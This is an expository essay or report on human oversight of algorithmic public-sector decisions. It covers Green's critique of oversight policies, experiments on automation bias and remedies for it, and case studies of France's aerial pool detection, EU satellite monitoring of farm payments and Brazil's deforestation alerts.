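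The Act places its only explicit duty on automation bias on the provider, while the authority controls most of the five conditions. Procurement is one place to connect the provider's duty with the conditions the authority controls. DLA Piper suggests that buyers ask before signing whether the system will log overrides and the reasons for them, how updates will affect training, and who may pause the system and how quickly.

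### Green's case against relying on oversight

All of this assumes that officials can do the job under the right conditions. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts it. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on two kinds of risk assessment tool in the United States. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of these seven defines the word precisely.

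Green observes that governments use human oversight to make doubtful algorithms acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had reservations about the program but relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green sees a contradiction in consulting a score that may not change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

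Green accepts that few laws rely on oversight alone. Canada's directive and the AI Act both also require assessments of the system itself. But Green found no policy that required an agency to test beforehand whether people could oversee the system.

His next and most important premise is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. A ban on "solely" automated decisions has no effect where an official already signs off on each decision. Discretion often makes matters worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Green sees a structural problem behind these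 findings. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

That reasoning is strongest for forecasts. A judge who doubts a risk score can only replace it with another guess, because nobody can look up whether a defendant will be arrested in two years' time. But an official can check whether a garden contains a pool, and a lawyer can check whether a judgment exists. On such questions, a person with access to the evidence can correct a machine that is faster and more often right. The more a draft opinion depends on weighing arguments, though, the more its reviewer's position resembles the judge's.

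Green concludes that because human oversight is weak, policies requiring it give false security and so help flawed systems into use. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not help where a system's purpose is unjust, since their work would only make it look more respectable. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, and answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". The service used the human reviewer to defend the algorithm, but this does not show that it would have given up the algorithm without that defence. Some agencies might instead have automated the decision completely.

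The last premise concerns blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concedes that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. His critics can use this concession, because a bad review deserves criticism even when the system is also bad, and the law can hold the leadership responsible without abandoning review.

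### Evidence that review can work, and Green's proposal

Green's own survey of the research contains evidence on the other side. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home because of abuse or neglect, and staff consult the score when they decide which reports to investigate. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff could override many of the program's errors. Supervisors have full discretion over these decisions. Staff who screen calls see the caller's report as well as the score, which may partly explain why they could override the errors.

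Making a preliminary decision before consulting the algorithm can also help reviewers. Green cites studies in which this improved people's performance with an algorithm. The EDPS recommends it for tasks that are not urgent, partly because a recorded first judgement makes automation bias easier to detect. A government lawyer, for example, could write down a provisional answer before opening the AI draft.

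These results show that "people cannot oversee algorithms" is too general, but they don't refute Green, who also cites research in which wrong advice made experts' judgements worse. Some staff catch many errors with some systems, but an authority cannot tell from a job description whether its own staff will do so.

That uncertainty favours Green's proposal for what he calls institutional oversight, which does not depend on his pessimism being fully justified. An agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the software was. Otherwise, the more discretion a decision requires and the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller its role should be. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also provide evidence that they can oversee it and that decisions improve as a result. Green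 suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then running experiments with practitioners, and continuing to monitor the system once it is in use.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the system until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

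A small town cannot afford two rounds of experiments before it buys a tool for summarising bills, and Green reserves the procedure for decisions above a certain level of importance. Members of the public may also be poor stand-ins for specialists, such as government lawyers, in such experiments. Even a successful trial can go out of date, because reviewers may become less watchful once a system has been right for months. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without it could make things worse for the people affected.

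EU law so far requires only part of what Green proposes. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, certain deployers, including public bodies, must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but that description can consist of a job title, a training course and an override button. Green would also require the results of a trial in which reviewers had to find the system's mistakes.

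## Automation bias among officials

Automation bias occurs when an official lets the system's answer take the place of her own checking. Reviewers also let mistakes through for other reasons. An official with a minute for each case, or with a manager who forbids changes, may confirm a flag that she doesn't believe. Experiments on automation bias with people who do this kind of work have given mixed results.

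### Acting on a wrong output, or failing to act on silence

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes automation bias as undue deference to an automated system. People defer unduly when they disregard contradictory information from other sources or don't search for it properly.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *AI Decision Bias Risk Among European Managers* (Radu, 2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output without verifying it, as when an official confirms a detected pool that is really a tarpaulin. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. An official may make this error by assuming that parliament did nothing about housing on a day when the bill tracker sent no alert.

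Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise earlier psychological research that attributes automation bias to a belief that automated systems are superior and a reluctance to do demanding mental work. They add that a machine can act as a "moral buffer", so that an official feels less responsible for a harsh decision if the automation seems to be in charge.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, which is a matter of attention. A complacent official stops watching a system that has run well for months and may leave some of its flags unopened. An official with automation bias may examine a flag attentively and still treat it as conclusive. Either can lead an official to overlook what the system has missed, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

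Anchoring means that a starting point, such as a first figure or draft, pulls later judgement towards it. If a lawyer rewrites half of an AI draft but keeps its framing of the question, the draft has still shaped her answer. Anchoring doesn't depend on a machine, since a junior colleague's draft could have the same effect.

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes about a group. An official with automation bias would accept a system's warning about anybody, while one who adheres selectively would accept it for one family and question it for another. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a related finding that police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. It also describes algorithm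 aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject advice that would have improved their decisions.

### Telling bias from reasonable reliance

Relying on a good tool is often reasonable. An official who accepts a pension calculation without repeating it by hand saves time and probably avoids errors of her own. Neither a high rate of agreement with the tool nor a single missed mistake therefore proves bias.

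A better test of automation bias is whether an official follows the system's output despite visible evidence against it. If the photograph on her screen plainly shows a trampoline and she confirms that it is a pool, she has trusted the system over what she could see. If nothing on the screen contradicted the flag, her mistake may have been reasonable.

The contrary evidence must also be strong enough to outweigh the system's record. Suppose that 90% of a system's flags are correct, so the odds that a flagged pool is real are nine to one. The official opens another photograph and sees only lawn. Suppose such a photograph would turn up for one in ten real pools, because trees or shade hide them, and for nine in ten false alarms. It is then nine times more likely if there is no pool, which makes the odds even. She could defensibly confirm or reject the flag, though checking a third photograph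 would be better. If only 49% of the system's flags were correct, as in the hypothetical pool example, the same photograph would leave about a 10% chance that the pool exists, and an official who confirmed the flag anyway would be deferring to the machine.

An authority therefore needs to know a system's precision before it accuses anyone of bias. It can then place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and make sure the screen shows decisive evidence against each one.

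Overreliance is harder to test for when a system flags nothing, because officials seldom see evidence of a missed case. The relevant questions are whether the official would have looked for herself without the system, and whether anybody has measured how often it misses cases. Relying on a bill tracker that reports nothing can be reasonable if somebody has checked that it misses only one relevant bill in a thousand, but it is hard to defend if nobody has checked.

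### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc included contrary evidence in their experiments. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents, so ordinary citizens can face decisions like this one.

For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human consultants had, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed evaluation, while a teacher with a higher score had the negative one. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was therefore following the score against evidence on the same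 screen.

The first two experiments used Dutch citizens and the third used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. In the second and third, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a Dutch name and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among citizens of Moroccan background.

| | Citizens, February 2020 | Citizens, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
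|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the score when it came from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed the score against a teacher with a Dutch name | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the score against a teacher with a Moroccan name | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The comparison of names covers only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

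None of the experiments gave evidence of automation bias. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed it significantly less. Roughly nine in ten participants rejected the score whatever its source. Some may even have given it too little weight, since they believed it to be 95% accurate, but the task had no correct answer against which to check this. A small bias may also have gone undetected, because even with the first two samples combined, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more.

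The evidence for selective adherence among citizens is weaker than the gap between 12.3% and 8.6% suggests. The gap is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned because they expected the effect in that direction, but not on a two-sided test. Among participants who had shown that they read the task properly, the gap was smaller and not significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that even a modest effect deserves attention, because surveys often fail to detect discrimination when people give answers that make them look good.

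They had also expected an algorithm to make selective adherence worse by making prejudice look objective. In the experiment, the share of participants following the score rose more from the Dutch name to the Moroccan one when consultants supplied it (6.2% to 12.9%) than when an algorithm did (10.6% to 11.6%). The difference between these two rises could be due to chance, so the results do not show that algorithms either strengthen or remove this bias.

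The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the Dutch government a few weeks before the survey. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select benefit claims for manual checks. Officials then wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

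A third of the civil servants in the survey mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the algorithm's score did not do significantly worse than the consultants' (6.9% against 8.8%). This fits the explanation that the scandal made civil servants more careful, but the researchers had not surveyed them before it, so they could not measure a change. They considered two alternatives. Professional training might protect officials from prejudice, although other research has found discrimination among trained officials too. Or the civil servants may have wanted to look fair, especially since their invitation came from a panel with links to the government. If the scandal did have an effect, nobody knows how long it lasted.

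Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that participants showed no automation bias because they had little experience of what such algorithms can do. Researchers have documented the bias well among pilots and medical staff, who work with reliable automation every day. Officials may defer more as they get used to automation.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission describe how they built an AI adviser, deliberately biased in one version, and tested professionals with it.

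The team first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant added rows of numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay the lender. The team used these results and the applicants' personal details to train systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

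In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the two countries then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had worked or how much those applicants had repaid. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

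Participants mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Always following either system would have earned most of them significantly more than their own choices did.

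Yet the advice changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, participants favoured women over comparable men. They showed no such preference with the fair system, and they favoured men with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Advice that people mostly ignore can have such an effect because small influences add up. The 477 users of the generic system made more than 5,700 choices, and a slight influence in the same direction on each one shows in the total. A test of individual reviewers might find automation bias in almost none of them, even though their combined decisions reflected the system's tendency to favour men.

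Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the Commission's summaries are easy to misread on this point. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that overseers are just as likely to follow a system whether or not it was designed to be fair, which a reader could take for blind obedience.

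They also conclude that participants overrode the fair system to favour the kind of candidate they preferred. People who said they preferred men did choose men more often, but this link was equally strong with the fair system, the generic one and no system at all. Participants seem to have acted on their existing preferences rather than selectively following advice that confirmed them. The finding therefore gives only limited support to selective adherence in the strict sense.

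In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

### Why studies disagree

Radu summarises a 2026 systematic review in which Romeo and Conti examined 35 peer-reviewed studies published between 2015 and 2025. They found automation bias consistently in high-stakes fields, including healthcare, law and public administration. Its main drivers were trust and task complexity, and overload and time pressure made it worse. Experience and expertise gave some protection, but experts under a heavy mental load were still susceptible.

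Radu's headline estimate is that 30.9% of European managers face a high risk of bias from AI. This is the share who spend at least four hours a day on the internet and have considerable authority at work. The figure does not measure how they treat an AI's advice.

One explanation for the conflicting results is that studies differ in how much effort it takes to check the machine. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that relying on a wrong output is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. Put as a rough formula, checking pays when

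p × v > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, v is what the reviewer gains by catching an error, and c is the effort of checking. The formula assumes that a check always finds the error.

The team tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with the help of a simulated AI. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot. The team measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a participant accepted.

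- In the first experiment, people accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes, but reduced overreliance in hard ones.
- The second compared the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right"). The directions took more effort to follow, and people who received them accepted more wrong answers. They did no better than people who had no explanation at all.
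- In the third, the route turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall. Average overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- The fourth raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, and overreliance fell.
- The fifth measured how much people valued the explanations. They valued them more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to follow.

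By this reasoning, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made automation bias unlikely, because their participants could find the contrary evidence by reading one small table. Checking a pool outline against a photograph takes about as little effort. Reading an eighty-page bill to check a one-page summary takes an official much more effort, and we can infer little about what she will do from experiments in which the evidence fits on one screen.

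Workload gives officials a further reason to skip checks, since every minute spent on one case is taken from another. Checking also has a lower expected benefit when errors are rare. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each check finds an error every 50 minutes on average if one output in five is wrong, as in the mazes, but only every 17 hours or so if one in a hundred is wrong. The official has to make the effort, but the owner or farmer bears most of the loss from a missed error, so it can be rational for the official to skip a check even when that is bad for the person affected.

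Romeo and Conti also note that a more accurate system can strengthen trust until people rely on it too much. Even so, fewer people may receive wrong decisions. If a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch half, 50 remain. If a better version makes only 10 errors and its more trusting reviewers catch one, 9 remain, even though the share of errors caught has fallen from 50% to 10%.

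The effort of checking doesn't explain everything. Participants in the Commission's experiment often declined to follow the system, even though following it took no effort and would have paid better. They received no feedback, so they couldn't find out that it performed better than they did. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest inexperience as an explanation for their own participants' behaviour. It is a weaker explanation here because 55% of the Commission's participants often used decision support systems at work, although this system was new to them.

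Rewards don't always work either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2019 study in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants barely changed their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when they could earn money for being right. Unlike a maze, a forecast of this kind has no solution that an attentive person can find.

### What the tested remedies achieve

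Reminding officials that they are responsible is probably the cheapest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants used an AI-based dashboard to preselect job applicants. Some received only general information about the system, some a warning that it could make errors, and some a reminder that the decision was their responsibility. To the researchers' surprise, the reminder did not make participants verify the recommendations more intensively. A statement above the signature line that the official bears full responsibility may help to assign blame later, but this result gives no reason to expect a better review.

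The warning about errors increased checking. People who received it also rated their decisions as better, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own work. More usefully, participants who checked more tended to select more suitable applicants. This is only a correlation, however, and careful people may both check more and choose better.

The Commission's experiment suggests that warnings have limits. Participants knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. They had been warned only of a general tendency, which did not help them recognise a bad recommendation in a particular pair. An official who is warned that the software confuses blue tarpaulins with water at least knows what to look for.

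Explanations help when they make an error easier to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly found no benefit, and they attribute this to explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. An outline drawn on a photograph is easy to check, like a highlighted route, while three paragraphs of legal reasoning from a language model take more work, like written directions. A link to the exact clause or page would be more useful to a lawyer than more prose.

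The mazes also make explanations look more useful than they may be elsewhere, because the researchers paired every wrong answer with a route that visibly passed through a wall. A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong conclusion with no visible sign of the error. In the Commission's experiment, participants with the generic system could see on the screen how it graded an applicant's gender and nationality, yet they followed its advice about as often as others followed the fair system's.

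Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing reviewers data that is less aggregated. A tax office, for example, could display the facts behind a suspicion score as well as the total, so that the official has something to check.

In the studies Green cites, people performed better when they decided before seeing the AI's output. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier test of a related approach, "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for instance by delaying its explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer correct ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an office that asks its staff which version they prefer may well choose a less effective one.

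A forcing measure can help officials catch more of the system's errors but still increase the number of wrong decisions, because they may also reject more correct advice. Suppose officials review 1,000 flags, of which 50 are wrong. At first they catch 20 of the wrong flags and mistakenly reject 10 correct ones, which leaves 40 wrong decisions. After the office introduces a forcing measure, they catch 35 wrong flags but mistakenly reject 40 correct ones, which leaves 55 wrong decisions. If the office had tested officials only with seeded errors, it would have recorded a clear success. It also has to include cases where the system is known to be right and count how often officials reject the correct advice.

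## Satellite inspection

Satellite and aerial inspection is useful for studying human review because somebody can usually visit the garden or field to see whether a flag was correct. France's search for undeclared pools, the EU's monitoring of farm payments and Brazil's deforestation alerts all start with aerial or satellite images, and all can end with somebody owing money. They differ in when a person first looks at the case and what that person can check.

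### The French search, from photograph to tax bill

The French tax authority (DGFiP) calls its system Foncier innovant, roughly "innovative property tax". Pirès Beaune and Amiel (2025) reviewed it for the finance committee of the National Assembly in *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences*. Their report and DGFiP's slides on the technical process, *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (2025), give more detail on the steps between the photograph and the tax bill.

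The photographs have a resolution of 25 centimetres, so a pool of four metres by eight covers about 500 pixels. A convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition software, draws the outlines. A program then squares off the corners and shifts each outline to fit the cadastral plan, the official map of land parcels, because the photograph and the plan don't line up exactly. After that, it compares the outline with the tax office's records. An official in the *département* checks each flag before anyone contacts the owner. The supplementary bill that may follow can reach four times the annual charge, depending on when the owner finished the pool, and failing to declare on time can bring a fine of €150.

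Reviewers need to know that the outline on the official's screen has already moved, because near a boundary even a small shift could put a pool on the wrong property. The software also assigns some pools to the wrong owner, for instance when a pool is closer to the neighbour's house than to its owner's.

The trial began in autumn 2021 in nine *départements* that had about a fifth of the taxed pools in mainland France. It led DGFiP to tax 20,356 more pools in 2022. DGFiP counted these after owners had replied, so the figure includes only pools that were taxed, and the number of flags was higher. The new finds equalled 2.6% of taxed pools in the Alpes-Maritimes and 12.8% in the Ardèche, the lowest and highest shares among the nine. If the base rate of undeclared pools varies by a similar amount, the same software will produce more false alarms for each real find in the Alpes-Maritimes than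 in the Ardèche.

By June 2023 the tax office had written to more than 120,000 owners across mainland France. The total is now nearly 140,000 pools, according to Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin*. The overseas *départements* joined at the end of 2024, partly because the software first had to be trained to distinguish blue roofs from pools.

The search for other undeclared buildings is spreading more slowly. It started in 2024 in a third of the *départements*, where the tax office was sending requests to owners by May 2025. The plan was to extend it to another third in 2025 and the last third in 2026. The search is older than recent headlines about garden sheds of 10 to 15 square metres suggest. SeniorActu's *Abris de jardin non déclarés* traces that size range to a 2023 statement by the tax authority.

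The tax authority now also uses these detections to update the cadastral plan. It expected to add about 280,000 new objects in a third of the *départements* by the end of 2025. Each object would carry a symbol showing that it comes from an aerial view. This is a sensible precaution because it will let future officials distinguish a surveyor's measurements from shapes that software drew and a colleague approved on a screen.

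### Three error rates for one system

Critics and defenders of the French system quote very different error rates, mostly because they are counting different things.

The tax authority told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that more than 60% of the automatic detections are false alarms. It chose the setting that produces them because a stricter one would have missed more untaxed property, which it considered unfair to owners who pay. It relies on its officials to reject the false alarms.

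A trade union gives a lower figure. ActuIA's *IA et fraude fiscale* quotes Magalie Billard of Solidaires Finances Publiques as saying that three to four pools in ten were errors during the test phase. This is probably the origin of the 30% error rate often attached to the 2022 trial. The union doesn't give the count behind its figure or specify whether it means errors before or after an official had reviewed the results.

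The main result the tax authority reported from the trial is that more than 94% of owners confirmed that their pool was taxable. This figure reflects the accuracy of the letters sent after review. Owners had a financial reason to deny it, so their confirmations are fairly credible, although some may have preferred paying about €200 a year to arguing. It is unclear how the authority counted owners who never answered.

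The first and last figures suggest that the officials stopped most of the false alarms. Suppose that, of 1,000 detections, 400 are real pools and 600 are false alarms. If the officials pass all 400 real pools and 94% of the resulting letters are right, they send about 426 letters, of which 26 are wrong. They have then stopped about 574 of the 600 false alarms, or 96%. The estimate is rough because the 60% describes the system in 2025 and the 94% comes from the trial three years earlier, but the officials' contribution would look small only if the software had changed a great deal between the two.

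The 94% confirmation rate doesn't measure how many real pools the officials rejected by mistake. If they had rejected a quarter of the real pools, they would have sent 300 correct letters, and with 19 wrong ones the rate would still be 94%. Complaints wouldn't reveal these mistakes either, because owners don't complain about not receiving a letter from the tax office.

### What a photograph leaves out

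Even a perfect outline of a real pool doesn't establish whether the pool is taxable. Under French rules, a private pool counts as built if it can't be moved without being demolished, regardless of its material or whether it contains water. From above, a large above-ground pool that the family takes down in September can look much like one set in concrete. Pirès Beaune and Amiel conclude that the officials' work goes beyond a visual check, because they often need to communicate with the owner to determine whether a pool is taxable.

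Another difficulty is establishing when a pool was completed, which affects how much back tax is owed. If a pool is missing from one photograph and present in the next, three years later, the owner could have finished it at any point in between. The date also affects exemptions. According to Actu-Juridique's *Zoom sur le projet Foncier Innovant de Bercy*, an owner who declares a pool within 90 days of completing it may be exempt from property tax, in full or in part, for up to two years, depending on the local council.

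Sheds are harder to assess from aerial photographs than pools. Boursorama lists some of the conditions for the French development tax, a one-off charge on new construction. The structure must be closed and covered, larger than five square metres and more than 1.80 metres high inside, and some councils exempt garden sheds of up to 20 square metres. An aerial photograph shows the roof and the approximate area, but not the ceiling height or whether there are walls on all sides, and the exemption is in a council resolution. Property tax follows different rules, so an official could be right about the shed and wrong about one of the two taxes.

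The land register may also name the wrong owner. Long delays in updating it have led the French tax office to send property tax bills to the wrong households. Between 2017 and 2024, the office cancelled tax for this reason in an average of about 394,000 cases a year, or 1.2% of those liable. This fell to about 135,000 cases in 2024, after the average delay in updating the register had dropped to an estimated 25 days. AI does not cause these errors, but a program that compares photographs with the register inherits them. An official who correctly confirms that a photograph shows a pool may therefore still write to someone who has sold the house.

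The cheapest way to establish most of these facts is to ask the owner, who knows when the builders left and can send an invoice, a permit or a photograph taken from the terrace. The official still has to judge the reply, because the owner has an interest in the outcome. A visit is worth its cost when the reply contradicts the image or when the answer depends on a measurement. It is also fairer to owners who can't easily produce documents or who didn't understand the letter. Pirès Beaune and Amiel add that many owners act in good faith, and that some pool builders wrongly tell customers they will owe no tax.

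### Farm payments in the EU

Agencies that pay farm subsidies can follow a field through the season, whereas the tax office looks at a photograph that may be years old. Since 2023, EU law has required member states to run an Area Monitoring System, which uses images from the EU's Sentinel satellites to check what farmers do on the land they claim subsidies for.

A farmer first draws the parcels on a digital map and declares what grows on each. Satellites pass over every few days, and software turns the images into a curve for each parcel that shows, for example, how green it is from week to week. A mown meadow loses much of its green within days, and a ploughed field shows as bare soil. The software compares the curve with the conditions for the payment, such as one cut of hay before a certain date, and assigns the parcel to a class.

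Agencies often describe these classes as traffic lights. Green means that the images match the claim, and red means that they contradict it. Yellow means that the result is inconclusive, perhaps because of clouds in the decisive week or because the parcel is too small. The most detailed Sentinel images have pixels ten metres square, so a strip of a tenth of a hectare covers ten of them, and most of those will include part of the neighbour's land. An agency that treated yellow as a mild form of red would therefore penalise farmers for having small fields.

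Officials usually review cases marked yellow or red. They can look at sharper images, ask the farmer for an explanation or send an inspector. The agency may also ask for a geotagged photograph, which the farmer takes with a phone app that records the place and time. The photograph provides evidence that the satellite did not, but the farmer chooses where to stand, so a genuine photograph may show only the well-kept half of a meadow.

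Farmers can also correct a claim after a warning, within limits set by the rules, so some errors that would have led to penalties are amended instead. This makes a false alarm less harmful than if the flag led straight to a sanction, provided that the farmer reads the message in time and feels able to disagree with it. A farmer who withdraws a valid claim because satellite data seemed to contradict it loses money because of the false alarm, but the agency's records will show a voluntary correction. It is a separate legal question whether automatically stopping a payment in the meantime already counts as a decision.

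Payments for green parcels generally go ahead without an official looking at the images. The main risk is that missed cases lose public money, rather than that the farmer loses out. To address this, EU law requires each member state to assess the quality of its system every year using a common method, report to the European Commission, and propose remedies for any weaknesses found. The French pool search has no such yearly assessment, although Pirès Beaune and Amiel asked for a report to Parliament on its results after the first round of tax collection.

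### Deforestation alerts in Brazil

In Brazil's deforestation alert system, DETER, a person examines the satellite image before any alert is issued. The National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has run DETER since 2004 to tell the authorities about new clearing in the Amazon while they can still act. Software processes the images so that bare soil stands out from vegetation and shade. Trained analysts then interpret the images on a screen and mark the areas where the forest is gone or degrading.

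The alert goes to IBAMA, the federal environmental agency. Its staff compare the outline with maps of protected areas and Indigenous lands, with clearing permits, and with the rural environmental register, where landholders record their own property boundaries. They choose which alerts to pursue, because there are more than field teams can visit. IBAMA can then fine the person responsible and embargo the cleared land, which forbids its use and can make it hard for the owner to get credit or sell cattle. The person can contest both the fine and the embargo.

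This creates two separate points of human review. INPE's analyst decides whether the forest has gone, which depends mostly on reading the image well. IBAMA's official has to decide whether the clearing was illegal and who did it, and the image helps little with either. Brazil's forest law lets landholders in the Amazon forest clear part of a property, typically up to a fifth, if they have authorisation, so clearings that look the same in an image can be illegal on one farm and lawful on the next. The permit may be in the files of a state agency that hasn't shared them.

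The register is weak evidence of who illegally cleared land, because landholders write their own entries and these can overlap. Somebody may have registered land that belongs to the state, or cleared land that another person had registered. A field visit can help, since inspectors may find the machines, workers or cattle, but it can be slow, expensive and dangerous. IBAMA therefore imposes some embargoes remotely, using only images and registry data. These are easiest to defend where no permit could exist, as on protected land that is closed to farming. On private land, the permit search has to make up for the missing visit, and a quick look at the satellite image before signing can't replace that search.

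In other alert systems, software marks the clearing without an analyst, which is faster and covers more ground. An agency that switched from DETER to one of these would lose INPE's human check, which its own officials may never have noticed because it took place before the alert reached them. The agency would then have to examine the images more carefully itself.

### One hundred thousand parcels

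How much this kind of review achieves depends heavily on how many correct and false flags reach it. In an invented example, a paying agency monitors 100,000 parcels, 2% of which breach the rules. The software detects 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other parcels. The officials who review the flags are fairly good but hurried. They accept 30% of the false flags and reject 10% of the correct ones.

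| | In breach | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Notice sent after review | 1,620 | 1,470 | 3,090 |

Only 27% of the flags are correct. Officials stop 3,430 notices that would have gone to farmers who had done nothing wrong. However, 48% of the notices they approve are still wrong, and these go to 1,470 farmers.

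To reach the 94% that the French tax authority reported for its letters, these officials could let through only about 100 of the 4,900 false flags, or 2%. That may be realistic if the typical false flag is a tarpaulin that anyone can recognise, but much less realistic if it is a meadow mowed under cloud, because the official checks the same cloudy images that the software used.

In that case, looking more carefully won't help much, and the agency needs other evidence. Suppose it writes to all 3,090 farmers before penalising anyone, and four in five of those who followed the rules clear themselves with a photograph, while nobody in breach manages to do so. Then 294 of the 1,914 remaining penalties are wrong, or 15%. The farmers' replies remove more than a thousand errors that the officials could not see, but farmers now have to do part of the work by proving that they followed the rules.

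The agency also fails to issue notices for 380 of the 2,000 breaches, because the software misses 200 and officials wrongly dismiss 180. A second official could find the 180 by reviewing the rejected flags, but the files contain no record of the 200 that the software missed.

Even a very thorough review of the flagged parcels can't reveal the breaches that the software missed. If there were 3,000 breaches instead of 2,000, and trees hid the additional 1,000 from the satellite, the software would still produce 1,800 correct flags, along with 4,850 false ones instead of 4,900. Reviewers would notice practically no difference, even though the system would now miss 1,200 breaches instead of 200 and its detection rate would fall from 90% to 60%. Besides inspecting some unflagged parcels, the agency could compare its results with a source that works in another way. In Brazil, one such source is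 PRODES, INPE's slower annual survey of clearing in the Amazon, which can show forest loss for which there was never an alert.

### How well people check marked images

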